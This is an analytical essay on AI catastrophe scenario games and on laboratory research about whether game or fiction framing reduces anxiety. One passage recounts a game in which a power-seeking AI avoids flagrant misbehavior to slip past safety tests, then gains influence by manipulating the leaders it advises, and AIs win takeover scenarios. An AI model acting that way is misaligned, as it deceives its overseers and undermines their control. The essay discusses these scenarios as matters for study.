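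The players struggled to decide in time who was responsible, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. The usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses seemed inadequate. State and local officials might face the campaign first, with poor communication from federal agencies and little understanding of the AI systems involved. RAND recommends faster ways to identify an attacker, clear leadership when a campaign crosses state lines, joint responses with allies, and partnerships with AI developers before any crisis. It also recommends that the government treat public trust as a national security priority, for example by supporting retraining and teaching people about AI.

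RAND could observe directly that the players had trouble identifying the attacker. They had partial information and limited time, and they couldn't reach a decision quickly enough. RAND also reports that players found that hostile narratives succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the narratives are convincing. But the players had no way to find this out, because no members of the public took part and the scenario already specified that the campaign would exploit public grievances. The claim may well be true, but supporting it would require surveys or experiments with real audiences.

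Another RAND report covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. Its five scenarios include Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and two about energy, one set in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The fifth, Business and Civil Society, also appears in the report on economic disruption. The two reports' dates also overlap, so they may include some of the same games and together cover fewer than 52. RAND's clearest case of a loss of control is still Robot Insurgency, for which Smith and colleagues reported only four runs.

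The scenarios differ much more than the conclusions. Each time, the conclusion is that the government needs better information, faster decisions and a plan ready in advance. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on games about a biological threat, proposes more monitoring of who has dangerous capabilities, better biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence work. The similarity might mean that the same weaknesses would hurt the government in any AI crisis. But the exercises are meant to produce such lists, so they would probably do so whatever the crisis was.

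The games test whether a group of informed people can agree on sensible advice in two hours. That is much narrower than the description given by Girven, a co-author of several of the reports, who says they are "testing whether society can maintain control" as machines respond faster and faster. RAND could also use the games to test its own recommendations, by giving one of the proposed playbooks to half the groups and none to the rest, then checking whether the playbook helped groups decide sooner or notice something the others missed.

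### Two games with opposite endings

Two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise, which had one player in common, come closer to a deliberate comparison. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both a catastrophe from AI and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other human players behaved roughly as they expected the real actors to, and the AIs won easily.

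The player's explanation is that China has less bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and international influence. If talks fail, it can continue the race and probably win, provided it is willing to accept some risk that AI will take over. China therefore has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. In the first game, China couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second, China could be ahead on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that weren't worried about losing control.

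This argument seems fairly persuasive, and a reader can assess it without trusting the game. The two results are weaker evidence. Chance decides the AI's goals, so the American and Chinese governments may have faced different opponents. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. Another participant thought that China could have played more boldly and wanted to try again. A consistent difference across ten runs of each version, with new players, would be much stronger evidence.

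Some details of the second game are useful even if the outcome isn't. The AI was eager for power, but some ethical constraints held it back. The companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehavior, which this AI would have avoided anyway. It gained much of its influence by advising the people in charge and exploiting conflicts among them. The player was not sure that real AI systems would be so persuasive. Physical control of the computers and the ability to write the AI's standing instructions also became important in a power struggle at an American AI company.

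The game raised the question of whether present safety tests would detect an AI that wanted power but avoided obvious wrongdoing. Safety researchers can investigate that question by other means, even if they don't believe events will unfold as they did in the game.

### Animal advocates try out their campaigns

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to test how well their usual strategies would work if AI advanced quickly and international tensions rose. They played a three-hour, four-round adaptation of the AI 2027 exercise. The organizers assigned roles based on expertise, and the roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein makers, funders, the media and advocacy groups.

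The story began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-run system for raising caged chickens in China and parts of Africa. The advocates launched large campaigns against it in Africa, but had little effect on consumers because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. Governments put food security ahead of animal welfare wherever people feared war, unemployment or higher prices. In the United States, some advocacy groups and funders lost their nonprofit status, and one frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president.

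Advocates had brief success with one tactic, a strike of vegan employees at a large AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. After the second round, the game's organizers announced that American companies had developed AGI. This made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them.

The organizers had decided when AGI would arrive, so the game isn't evidence of how long such strikes would remain effective. But it does illustrate that employees of AI companies have influence only while the companies need them, which advocates could easily overlook. An organization counting on sympathetic employees can take this into account whenever it expects AGI to arrive.

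The exercise was less successful as a test of existing strategies. One player thought the animal groups had been badly underprepared and that probably nobody had worked out a proper strategy beforehand. The conflict between the United States and China also took up most of several rounds and ended with the two countries close to a world war. An earlier game about animals and AGI had ended in much the same way. The organizers said they would make players devote more of their actions to animals next time. They described the results as a starting point for discussing strategy, not a prediction.

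Even so, at least one player, seeing that ordinary campaigns had no time to work in the game, came to believe that the real-world chance to influence the future for animals was quickly disappearing. But the players had so little time only because the organizers had set the pace.

### What players believed and felt afterwards

Gruetzemacher and colleagues were at first unsure that a game could greatly change what players believed about AI, but they now think it can. They report that playing made discussing transformative AI seem normal, so players could talk openly about subjects that might otherwise have seemed too speculative or controversial at work. This is plausible because everyone has to assume for a few hours that such AI is coming, so nobody risks looking foolish by bringing it up. It would be useful to know whether colleagues who played together were still discussing the subject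 a month later, but the facilitators could not see this.

They also had the impression that many players became humbler about planning after other teams thwarted their good intentions, and came to understand the motives of governments and companies better. Players paid more attention to cybersecurity and computing power. In the first few turns, especially before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they worried mostly about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and only later about catastrophes. This last shift is weak evidence of learning, because more powerful systems appear in the later turns, so players would have had to change the subject even if their opinions had stayed the same.

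Players often rejected the idea of a future in which a single company grows rich enough to take control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this under the heading of misconceptions, though they grant that the players may have been realistic about how markets work. An evaluation that counted players as having learned whenever they moved closer to the designers' views could report success even if those views were wrong.

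The facilitators describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after games, and they promised a more rigorous evaluation. In the preprint of their paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) listed an evaluation of players by Lara Mani and colleagues as forthcoming. Mani had contributed to the online version of the game. In the article that followed in 2025, they wrote that this research used surveys and interviews and was still under way. It does not seem to have been published since, although it may have appeared somewhere less visible. HvA, a university of applied sciences in Amsterdam, collected questionnaire answers from 10 people who attended a pilot game on a related subject. But that game was about the ethics of AI, not a catastrophe, and 10 answers are too few to support much.

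There is even less evidence about how players felt. *AGI development role-playing game* describes Intelligence Rising as "very entertaining", and another group wrote that they had a great time playing it. One player in the animal advocates' game said afterward that it had made them sad. People can enjoy a game and still be upset by what happened in it. These reactions also come from people who chose to share them, and players who found the experience unbearable might not have done so.

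Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that people who played in person tended to think of more creative moves than people who played online, and were often more engaged, partly because email distracted them less. They didn't measure this, and they don't say whether the in-person players were also more frightened.

The facilitators are more open about their own feelings. They write that the games made the uncertainty of the future more visceral, that they swing between optimism and pessimism, and that it can be hard to reconcile the pace of AI progress with their daily lives. They had spent those years working on AI risk while the technology advanced quickly, so the games may not be the main cause of these feelings. But repeated play doesn't appear to have made them comfortable with the subject.

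It is unclear whether anyone has measured players' anxiety in a game about an AI catastrophe. Designers could start by giving players a short, standard anxiety questionnaire before play and again after the debrief. A change in scores would not show that the game caused it, but the questionnaire would at least cover players who never write about the experience.

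## Why a playful frame might make frightening futures easier to think about

Even without such measurements, at least four theories suggest that a game might make an AI catastrophe less distressing to think about. They differ on which part of the game would reduce the distress, so designers following different theories would build different games.

Most scenario games combine playful framing, which means presenting an activity as a game, with fictional framing, which means telling people that what they see or do is not real. An experimenter could separate the two. A written story about an escaped AI has only the fictional framing, while a contest to predict next year's AI systems could have only the playful one. Both differ from playfulness, a personality trait that makes some people more inclined than others to find amusement or interest in a situation.

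One case helps to tell the theories apart. A civil servant has spent three hours playing the prime minister of her country. In the last round, a rival government attacks to stop her country's leading company from finishing its AI system. After a bad dice roll, the facilitator announces that missiles have destroyed the capital and most other cities, and the game ends.

### Play as a world of its own

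*Homo Ludens* (Huizinga, 1949), a study of play in human culture, describes play as something people enter freely, knowing that it stands outside ordinary life. It has its own place and rules, and a definite end. A civil servant who read about an attack in a report at work might feel that she had to do something about it. In a game, she can think the same attack through and then stop.

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson argued that players exchange some signal that means "this is play". He got the idea in 1952 while watching two young monkeys pretend to fight at the San Francisco zoo. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) explains that a playful nip stands for a bite but doesn't mean what a bite would mean. Similarly, the prime minister in a scenario game can threaten to bomb a rival's data center, and the colleague playing the rival has no reason to take it personally.

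Huizinga and Bateson both thought that people can have strong feelings within the frame of play. Huizinga warns that any game can "wholly run away with the players". Bateson compares play with psychotherapy, in which a patient may come to love or hate the therapist. The frame of therapy lets these feelings reach their full strength and lets the patient and therapist discuss them. On this view, a game could make a catastrophe easier to talk about while leaving it just as frightening.

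The civil servant might therefore feel terrible when the missiles land, but she should recover soon after the facilitator ends the game and everyone goes back to using their real names. If the game trailed off without a clear ending, she should take longer to recover.

Games about AI catastrophes fit this theory imperfectly in two ways. Huizinga insists that play done on orders is no longer play, so an official whose manager sent her may never enter the playful frame. Bateson distinguishes play from threat, in which a clenched fist refers to a punch that may still come. A game about an AI catastrophe resembles both, because the missiles are invented but the organizers believe that something like the attack could happen, and that possibility remains after the game ends.

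If a playful frame stops fear from carrying over into ordinary life, it may also stop the lessons from carrying over. Caillois, in *Man, Play and Games*, describes games as unproductive, leaving everything as it was at the start except for any property that changes hands among the players. The organizers of a serious game, however, want it to have effects after it ends.

### Turning a threat into a problem with moves

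According to appraisal theories, what people feel depends on how they interpret a situation, including whether it matters to them, who is to blame and whether they can cope. People tend to experience a situation as a threat if they expect it to overwhelm them, and are more likely to experience it as a challenge if they think they can manage it. Reappraisal means changing an emotion by changing the interpretation.

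A game could encourage reappraisal by giving people something to do. A reader of a news story about an AI race can only worry about it, but a player of Intelligence Rising works with teammates to choose two policy actions each turn. If having something to do is what helps, then calling the exercise a game should matter little, people who only watch should be more anxious than those who play, and a game in which no move makes any difference should help hardly anyone.

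The attack therefore comes at about the worst possible time. In the second round, the prime minister could still have called an ally or moved her government abroad. After the last round she has no moves left, and the challenge becomes a threat again. Intelligence Rising has the same problem, because it usually stops once a transformative system arrives. A debrief might restore some sense of control by identifying a decision that would have prevented the war, but it might also replace her fear with guilt, because she made the wrong decision.

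Psychologists often describe playfulness as a talent for reframing situations. Shen and Crawley (2025), in *How does playfulness (re)frame the world?*, distinguish two things this could mean. Playful people might see everything through "rose-tinted glasses", or they might see the dangers as clearly as anyone else but be better at noticing what they can still enjoy or improve. Shen and Crawley's survey during the COVID-19 pandemic favored the second description, which is also the effect a designer should want from a game. But people who are playful by temperament may differ in many ways from a worried official who is asked to play a game, so the survey provides little evidence about how the game would affect her.

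### Being someone else, somewhere else

People tend to feel less threatened by events that are far away, far in the future, unlikely or happening to somebody else. A scenario game can combine several forms of this psychological distance, for example by having a Canadian player act as the Chinese defense minister in 2034. According to Seppänen, Toivanen and colleagues (2021), in *The Paradox of Fiction Revisited*, drama teachers deliberately create distance by approaching difficult subjects through roles or an invented time or place, so that knowing the scene is unreal acts as a "protective shield".

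The civil servant had little of this protection, because she was playing the leader of her own country and the missiles hit the city where her family lives. She would probably have been less upset playing the leader of a foreign country, and less still if the country had been imaginary. Her role may even have made the danger feel closer, because it made her responsible for preventing a nuclear war, which nobody asks of her in ordinary life. RAND's players in the 1950s felt crushed by that kind of responsibility.

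Distance also conflicts with one of the reasons for playing. CSER wants Intelligence Rising to make the risks of advanced AI feel more plausible, and a more plausible danger feels closer. A designer could perhaps keep the events realistic and create distance by giving players unfamiliar roles, but then officials would get less practice at their own jobs.

### Practice at thinking about it

Therapists treat phobias by having patients repeatedly face what they fear in safe conditions. Someone who avoids spiders feels relief each time, which encourages her to keep avoiding them. She never finds out that she could have coped. With repeated exposure, her fear may fade as spiders become familiar, or she may learn that the harm she expected does not happen.

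People who find AI catastrophes too frightening to consider might close an article or change the subject. A game keeps them in contact with the idea for several hours, much as exposure therapy keeps a patient in contact with what she fears. But most spiders are harmless, so a patient who loses her fear of them sees the danger more accurately. A civil servant who plays a game about a war over AI learns nothing about whether such a war is likely. At most, she learns that she can spend an afternoon imagining one and then return to ordinary life.

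Exposure should work only if the game is at least somewhat frightening and people play more than once. This conflicts with psychological distance, since a game too remote to make players feel anything gives them no practice. A rise in anxiety during the first game would therefore not be a failure. The greater danger is that the civil servant goes home at her most frightened, feels relieved to have escaped and declines the next invitation. Bloomfield advised waiting before the debrief so that feelings could fade, and if exposure is what helps, the players should probably wait together.

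The continuing unease of Intelligence Rising's facilitators, who had far more exposure than any player, counts slightly against the theory.

### A game may frighten people, or stop them taking the danger seriously

Philosophers have long puzzled over why people cry at the deaths of fictional characters. One way to state this puzzle, known as the paradox of fiction, is as three claims that each seem true but can't all be true: people feel real emotions about fictional events, they know the events aren't real, and nobody can feel a real emotion about something without believing it is real.

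Some philosophers give up the first claim and say that the emotion is only make-believe. Others give up the third and say that vividly imagining something is enough to cause real emotion. If the second group is right, reminding players that it is only a game may do little to protect them. Bateson gives the example of a man terrified by a spear that seems to fly out of a 3D film. In a study by Seppänen and colleagues, a student teacher felt annoyed and taken aback when a partner in an improvised scene was rude, despite knowing that the rudeness was part of the exercise.

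The argument is stronger for games about real dangers than for most fiction. The prime minister is invented, but nuclear weapons are real and the civil servant may believe that governments could really fight over AI, so her fear is not paradoxical. Still, the paradox shows only that a fictional frame need not remove fear, and the case for games doesn't require it to. Playing through the attack only has to be easier to bear than reading a briefing about it.

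Play might also calm people by making them take the catastrophe less seriously, which is a bad reason to be calm. After the missiles land, the players may laugh at the dice, compare scores and ask who won. The civil servant might go home relaxed because she thinks of her country's destruction as a lost match. Researchers using an anxiety questionnaire would count this as a success. Similar detachment may explain why players in the RAND mathematicians' game were so quick to use hydrogen bombs.

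### Whether less anxiety is desirable

Research on fear appeals, messages meant to change people's behavior by frightening them, offers some guidance on how much fear is useful. The communication researcher Kim Witte's extended parallel process model describes two judgments people make about such a message.

In one model of how people respond to frightening messages, they first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message and never consider what to do, according to the summary of the model in *A Tailored Motivational Messages Library*, a project on treating sleep apnea. If the threat seems serious, they ask whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who answer yes to both try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Others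 try to control their fear, and *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* says their responses include avoidance, rejecting the message and playing down the threat.

This makes the civil servant's laughter hard to interpret. She may have left the frame of the game, as Huizinga would expect, or she may have just watched every plan fail and be telling herself the scenario was silly.

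The evidence supports the model only in part. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest of the main meta-analyses, combined 248 samples with 27,372 people. Compared with milder messages or none, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The average effect was 0.43 when the message included assurance that people could do something effective and 0.21 when it did not. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

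*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used stricter criteria and reached a less favorable conclusion. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Six studies are not many, but the design is a better test of the model. Tannenbaum and colleagues mixed behavior with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change, and mostly compared messages from different studies.

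Intentions can be a poor guide to behavior. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran and colleagues, 2014) found the largest effects when experimenters raised people's sense of risk, their belief that a response would work and their confidence that they could carry it out, all together. Even then, the effect was 0.98 on intentions and only 0.45 on behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviews 54 articles on vaccination, only one of which measured behavior. That article found that adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Players who resolve to work on AI safety just after a game ends in catastrophe may likewise not follow through.

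The two kinds of efficacy also seem to differ in importance. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) analyzed 158 comparisons and found that fear appeals worked better when they included information that the recommended action was effective. Telling people that they were capable of doing it made no detectable difference. This is a problem for games about AI, because nobody has an equivalent of the tetanus vaccine for a loss of control. They cite earlier work suggesting that people fall back on their experience and prior beliefs when a message leaves out efficacy. Most people have heard of vaccines, but few have any idea what would stop an escaped AI system, so a frightening game that offers no answer may do worse than the average of 0.21 suggests.

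A game can offer players a response to a frightening future, but the facilitator decides whether that response works. If every treaty holds, players may leave with more confidence in treaties than the real world would justify. They may also confuse their character's power with their own. A civil servant playing a prime minister can sign an agreement in the game, but may not be able to get a meeting with anyone who could sign one in reality. The gap would be much smaller for a real minister, which is a reason to expect games to help officials more than the general public.

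Making people less afraid may do little harm if they remain concerned. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples and found no difference in effect, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one in either direction. But these studies, mostly about health, measured whether people moved toward a recommendation. A scenario game often has no recommendation, and its organizers want people to think well. Less anxiety would probably help someone too frightened to think about AI at all, while someone who is barely worried might need more.

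### Results that would settle the matter

Each theory predicts something that an experiment could fail to find.

| Theory | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frame | Strong feelings during play that fade quickly after a clearly marked end | Distress lasts equally long whether or not organizers call it a game and mark its end |
| Appraisal | Players who can affect events are less anxious than people who watch the same events | Watching helps as much as playing |
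| Psychological distance | Anxiety falls as the role, place and date become more remote | Players are as upset about an invented country as about their own |
| Exposure | Fear and avoidance decline over several games | Players stay as frightened, or become less willing to return |

To tell whether the game had done any good, researchers would need to measure more than players' anxiety. They would also need to ask how serious and how likely players consider the danger, and check a month later whether players were still willing to think about it, perhaps by offering them a briefing. If anxiety and perceived danger both fell, although nothing in the game gave grounds for optimism, play would probably have made the danger seem unserious. If players stayed just as anxious but more of them accepted the briefing, the game would still have been useful.

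## Laboratory experiments on games, fiction and anxiety

Psychologists have tested several of these ideas in laboratories, although apparently never with a game about an AI catastrophe. They usually change one thing, such as the name of a task or what people believe about a picture, and compare how people feel. This makes the cause of a difference much easier to find than in a scenario game, where the players, the story and the facilitator all vary at once.

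### Calling a task a game

The simplest experiment would give everyone the same task and tell only some of them that it was a game. Andreas Lieberoth's 2015 experiment, "Shallow Gamification", took roughly this approach, separating the appearance of a game from its rules. *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* (Leutner, Codreanu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that calling a task a game is enough to increase people's interest and enjoyment, though these findings do not cover anxiety.

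Research on tests comes closer to the question, because many people are afraid of tests. Leutner and colleagues cite a study in which people took an exam on multimedia systems either on paper or in a version with game elements. Those who took the game version were less anxious and scored higher. But the two versions differed in more than name, so the word "game" may have contributed little to these results.

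Leutner and colleagues also ran their own study of anxiety, in which 85 paid volunteers played short games that measure mental ability. Men and women did not differ significantly in how anxious the games made them, and anxiety did not directly predict how well people played. The team, which has ties to HireVue, a company that sells hiring tests, takes these results as evidence that game-based tests help with anxiety. The evidence is weak because men and women might have been equally anxious, and neither result comes from a comparison with an ordinary test. The team also collected feedback from 4,778 job applicants, far more of whom liked the games than disliked them, but this feedback again measures satisfaction.

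So the label probably makes people more willing to take part, which could matter for a subject many would rather avoid. There is little evidence that it makes them less afraid once they start.

### Telling people that a task is a threat or a challenge

Appraisal theories predict that people will be calmer if they see a situation as a challenge they can meet. Porter and Goolkasian (2019), in *Video Games and Stress*, tried to use instructions to vary how players saw a game. In their experiment, 148 psychology students played either the fighting game Mortal Kombat or the puzzle game Tetris for 15 minutes. The researchers told half of the students to do as well as they could and to think of the game as a chance to overcome a challenge. They told the other half to win all ten matches or score 50,000 points, and said that they would evaluate each student's performance and speed.

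Just before play, the students given threatening instructions felt more worried, fearful and anxious than the others, by about 0.46 standard deviations (converted from the published test statistics). After play, this gap was smaller and could have been due to chance, but the same students were more frustrated, angry and disappointed than the others, by about 0.56 standard deviations. Their heart-rate variability, which tends to fall under stress, was lower during the first five minutes of play, though the difference was barely significant. The instructions had no effect on blood pressure.

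No group received neutral instructions, so the challenge instructions may have calmed people, or the threatening ones may have alarmed them. The frustration could also have come from missing a target, which only one group had been given. Porter and Goolkasian had deliberately made the games too hard for anyone to win all ten matches, and the Mortal Kombat players won about two on average whichever instructions they received, so the group with a target missed it by a wide margin. Players of an AI game may likewise leave frustrated, however well they played, if the organizers say that their job is to prevent a catastrophe and the rules make this nearly impossible.

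Across all the groups, the students' anxious feelings rose from 1.9 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 8 as the game approached, then fell to 1.6 once it was over. Researchers who measured anxiety only on arrival and at the end would have recorded a fall and might have attributed it to the game, when the students may just have been relieved to finish.

After play, the Mortal Kombat players in the experiment had higher systolic blood pressure than the Tetris players, but they were also more excited and confident and less frustrated. This suggests that people can enjoy a game without being calm.

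*Opportunity or Risk?* (Chen and Qu, 2021) included a neutral group. Its 97 participants, students in Singapore, memorized lists of digits and then repeated the task after receiving one of three sets of instructions. The opportunity group heard that they had done very well and that the top 10 percent would earn extra course credit. The risk group heard that others had done very well and that anyone in the bottom 10 percent would have to explain their poor performance to a teaching assistant. The neutral group heard nothing of this kind.

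In the risk group, the average sense of threat rose from 1.16 to 1.39 on a scale of 1 to 4, and positive feelings declined. Negative feelings, such as being tense or nervous, did not change reliably across the whole sample. When Chen and Qu analyzed men and women separately, only the women in the risk group, a sample of just 19, had reacted measurably. The opportunity group remembered slightly longer lists than before but felt no less threatened.

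The opportunity group's sense of threat began at 1.15 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could hardly fall. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that instructions can alarm people more easily than they can reassure them. It is also little evidence about whether a reassuring introduction would help somebody who is frightened about AI, because that person would start much higher on the scale. It does suggest that a facilitator could make matters worse by stressing what players stand to lose.

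### Telling people that a distressing picture is fake

Much of the laboratory research on reappraisal uses unpleasant photographs. In *Effects of Differential Strategies of Emotion Regulation*, 30 people rated pictures meant to provoke anxiety or sadness. They found the pictures less unpleasant when they reappraised them than when they simply looked at them. For the anxiety pictures, the difference was about 0.9 standard deviations (converted from the test statistic).

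Telling people that a picture is fake is one kind of reappraisal, but experimenters often mix it with others. In *Social reappraisal of emotions is linked with the social presence effect*, a psychotherapist on video sometimes told people that the pictures were staged and sometimes that the pictures had nothing to do with them. Mixing the two may be a sensible way to help someone, but it cannot isolate the effect of fiction, because a picture can be real and still have nothing to do with the viewer.

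Some experiments changed only whether the material was labelled real or fictional. Seppänen and colleagues describe one by Geen in which people watched videos of fights. Those who thought the fights were real had stronger blood pressure and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) responses. In another, by Mocaiber and colleagues, emotional pictures produced a weaker electrical response in the brain when people believed they were fictional. These results support the idea that knowing something is unreal offers some protection.

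*Automatic control of negative emotions* (Christou-Champi, Farrow and Webb, 2014) is the most direct test of the phrase "they are fake". Over three sessions, participants saw 150 pictures of injured body parts. One group practiced telling themselves that the injuries were fake, made by the film industry with special effects. A control group saw the same pictures and only pressed a key when an injury appeared. Everyone rated how they felt from 1 (extremely negative) to 11 (extremely positive).

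Before training, the groups averaged 3.3 and 3.4. In the first session, the group using the phrase averaged 6.4 and the control group 4.0. The group using the phrase also got faster at calming down with practice, from 3.2 seconds per picture in the first session to 2.6 in the last.

Two weeks later, Christou-Champi and colleagues showed all three groups short films of war violence, an infestation of fly larvae and other unpleasant scenes, without suggesting that any of it was fake. The trained group averaged 6.5, the control group 3.8, and the group with no training 3.5. The trained and control groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect for a few hours of practice.

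The reported effect is probably an overestimate. The trained group had only eight people, and they could guess that the experimenters hoped they would feel better. Heart-rate variability is harder to fake than a rating, but the groups differed on it only in the final session, and that difference would not have been statistically significant in a standard two-sided test.

The trained group seems to have carried the habit of calming themselves over to films that nobody had called fake. If this effect is real, an official who learned in a game to feel calm about an AI catastrophe by thinking of it as a story might also stay calm when reading a true report of an escaped system. She would be less anxious, but she could also be slower to act.

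In *Social good reappraisal as a novel and effective emotion regulation strategy*, Tsai, Hawkesworth and colleagues (2024) tested a way to calm down without treating the danger as unreal. They randomly assigned 204 adults to use one of two techniques while viewing upsetting photographs. The distancing group tried to feel detached, for example by imagining that the photograph was a screenshot from a movie. The social good group imagined being in a powerful position and protecting people from harm. After each photograph, participants rated how negative it made them feel, from 1 to 9.

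| | Just looking | Using the technique | Reduction in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distancing | 5.89 | 3.65 | 1.62 |
| Social good | 6.03 | 4.72 | 0.95 |

Distancing worked better, but imagining oneself as a protector produced a reduction more than half as large, and people found the two about equally easy. This is somewhat encouraging for scenario games, since a player acting as a prime minister trying to stop an AI attack also has power and is trying to protect people. However, the player can fail in front of everyone, whereas nothing in the photographs could contradict what participants imagined.

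Tsai and colleagues told both groups that the aim was to feel less emotion, so some people may have lowered their ratings to be cooperative. The same problem affects most experiments that teach people to reappraise.

### When knowing that it is fiction makes little difference

A better way to avoid this problem is to tell people that something is fiction without hinting at how they should feel. Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues (*Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, 2023) did this with a 25-minute video of a real police interview, in which a Canadian air force officer gradually confesses to murder. They told some viewers that it was real and others that professional actors had improvised it for a web series, for which they invented a director and credits.

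Afterwards, the viewers rated how upsetting they had found the video, from 0 to 100. The average was 43 among the 44 people who thought it was real and 50 among the 42 who accepted that it was fiction. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what a protective effect of fiction would produce. A rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 5 points less upset to 18 points more upset for the fiction group. Knowing that the video was fiction therefore seems unlikely to have a large calming effect, at least for this video.

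Thompson and colleagues left out another 37 people who had been told that the video was fiction but suspected it was real. Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, because those who doubted what they were told may differ in other ways from those who believed it. But including them changes little, since everyone in the fiction condition averaged about 47. More seriously, even the people who accepted that the video was fiction were not very sure of it, rating their belief while watching at an average of only 50 out of 100. Players in a scenario game have no such doubts, so the fictional frame might protect them more.

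Viewers who thought the video was fiction identified more with the murderer (by 0.43 standard deviations) but paid less attention (by 0.46). Thompson and colleagues made many comparisons, so either result could be due to chance. If the results replicate, presenting a game as fiction might help players see a crisis from the point of view of a hostile government or a dangerous AI without making the crisis any less upsetting.

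Seppänen and colleagues compared a real unpleasant experience with an acted one. Each of the 39 students first had a ten-minute interview with someone who belittled their answers, interrupted them and looked bored. The interviewer was secretly an actor. The students then did improvisation exercises in which they knew a partner would reject them in the same three ways.

The students reacted physically to both the interview and the exercises. Activity in the frowning muscle and a pattern of brain activity associated with wanting to withdraw did not differ reliably between the two. Skin conductance responses were somewhat stronger in the exercises, while heart rate was lower. Students who reacted strongly to the real rejections also tended to react strongly to the fictional ones on most measures.

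This does not establish that the two experiences were equally unpleasant. The sample was too small to detect anything but large differences, and the exercises always came second, when the students might have been tired or more relaxed. The rejections were also mild. On average, students rated their stress below 2 on a scale of 0 to 5. The exercises may also have worked because part of the rejection was real. Even if the partner did not mean it, the student had to keep talking to someone who was ignoring her.

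Seppänen and colleagues mention a similar effect in a computer game in which players toss a ball to one another. People who were left out felt hurt even when they knew the other players were a computer program. In a game about AI, a player whose ally breaks a treaty has also been treated badly by someone in the room, while the missiles exist only in the facilitator's description. A colleague's betrayal might therefore upset players more than the destruction of a country. Facilitators could check this by asking players which moments bothered them most.

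Earlier research on fiction and anxiety seems inconsistent. Seppänen and colleagues cite a study in which film clips caused as much sadness and anxiety when people thought they were fictional as when they thought they were based on real events. Thompson and colleagues cite another study, which found that fiction can cause sadness without the anxiety that real events normally bring. Both findings could be true if anxiety depends less on whether a story is true than on whether it concerns the person hearing it. A true story about a stranger's death, for example, may be sad but give the listener no reason to be anxious. If anxiety works this way, telling players that an AI catastrophe is fictional would not reduce their anxiety much, because they worry that something similar could happen to them.

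### Playing a game at all, and what to compare it with

Wang, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Beyond entertainment*, measured state anxiety in 130 students before and after they played a game. The students were close to graduating, a time when many worry about finding work. In one game, Taoyuan: Deep in the Village, players manage a traditional Chinese village with local crafts and scenery in the style of ink paintings. The comparison game, My Ranch Life, involved similar tasks but no cultural heritage. Everyone played for about 30 minutes and filled out the State Anxiety Inventory, a standard 20-question questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. Wang and colleagues report that the heritage game reduced anxiety more than the comparison game did.

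The ranch game was an active control, meaning that the comparison group did an activity as similar as possible to the main group's. If half of the students had played the village game while the others sat in a waiting room, the players might have ended up calmer because they had something to do, because they expected a game to relax them or because waiting is boring. These influences cannot easily explain a difference between two groups that play similar games.

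An experiment with an active control can only test the differences between its groups. Everyone in the experiment by Wang and colleagues played a game, so it is evidence about cultural heritage, not about play. Even an equal fall in anxiety in both groups would not have shown that games reduce anxiety, because the students might have relaxed just as much after reading a magazine or from getting used to the laboratory. The conclusion about heritage is also uncertain, because the two games were different products and one might have had better music or a gentler pace.

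Wang and colleagues argue that the village game works by giving players a cultural identity and an attachment to the place, which help them become absorbed. They also surveyed 473 people who had played it. But because the survey measured everything at once, it cannot show that attachment came before calm, and calm players may find it easier to become attached to a village.

For games about catastrophes, the subject matter is a bigger problem. The students were probably worried about exams, money and jobs, and half an hour in the game's peaceful village may have helped by letting them think about something else. A game about an AI catastrophe makes players think about the thing that worries them. A closer comparison would be a game about failing to find a job after graduation.

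### From pictures and tests to AI catastrophes

In nearly all of these experiments, people had no reason to worry once the experiment was over. A picture of an injured toe is upsetting mainly because the injury looks real, so believing it is fake removes most of the reason to be upset. Somebody who fears a real war over AI still has reason to fear it after being told that a scenario is fictional, so the large effects with photographs probably overstate how much a fictional frame would calm her.

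Exams and rejection are better comparisons in this respect, because students can fail and people do get rejected. But people have experience of both and know roughly how bad they are, whereas nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Students can also console themselves that they will get another chance, which someone who expects to die in an AI catastrophe cannot do.

Most of the experimenters also measured effects within seconds or minutes. Christou-Champi and colleagues followed up after two weeks, but with only eight trained people. None of these experiments could show whether a game that calms players for an afternoon still gives them nightmares, or whether one that upsets them that day makes the subject easier to discuss the following month.

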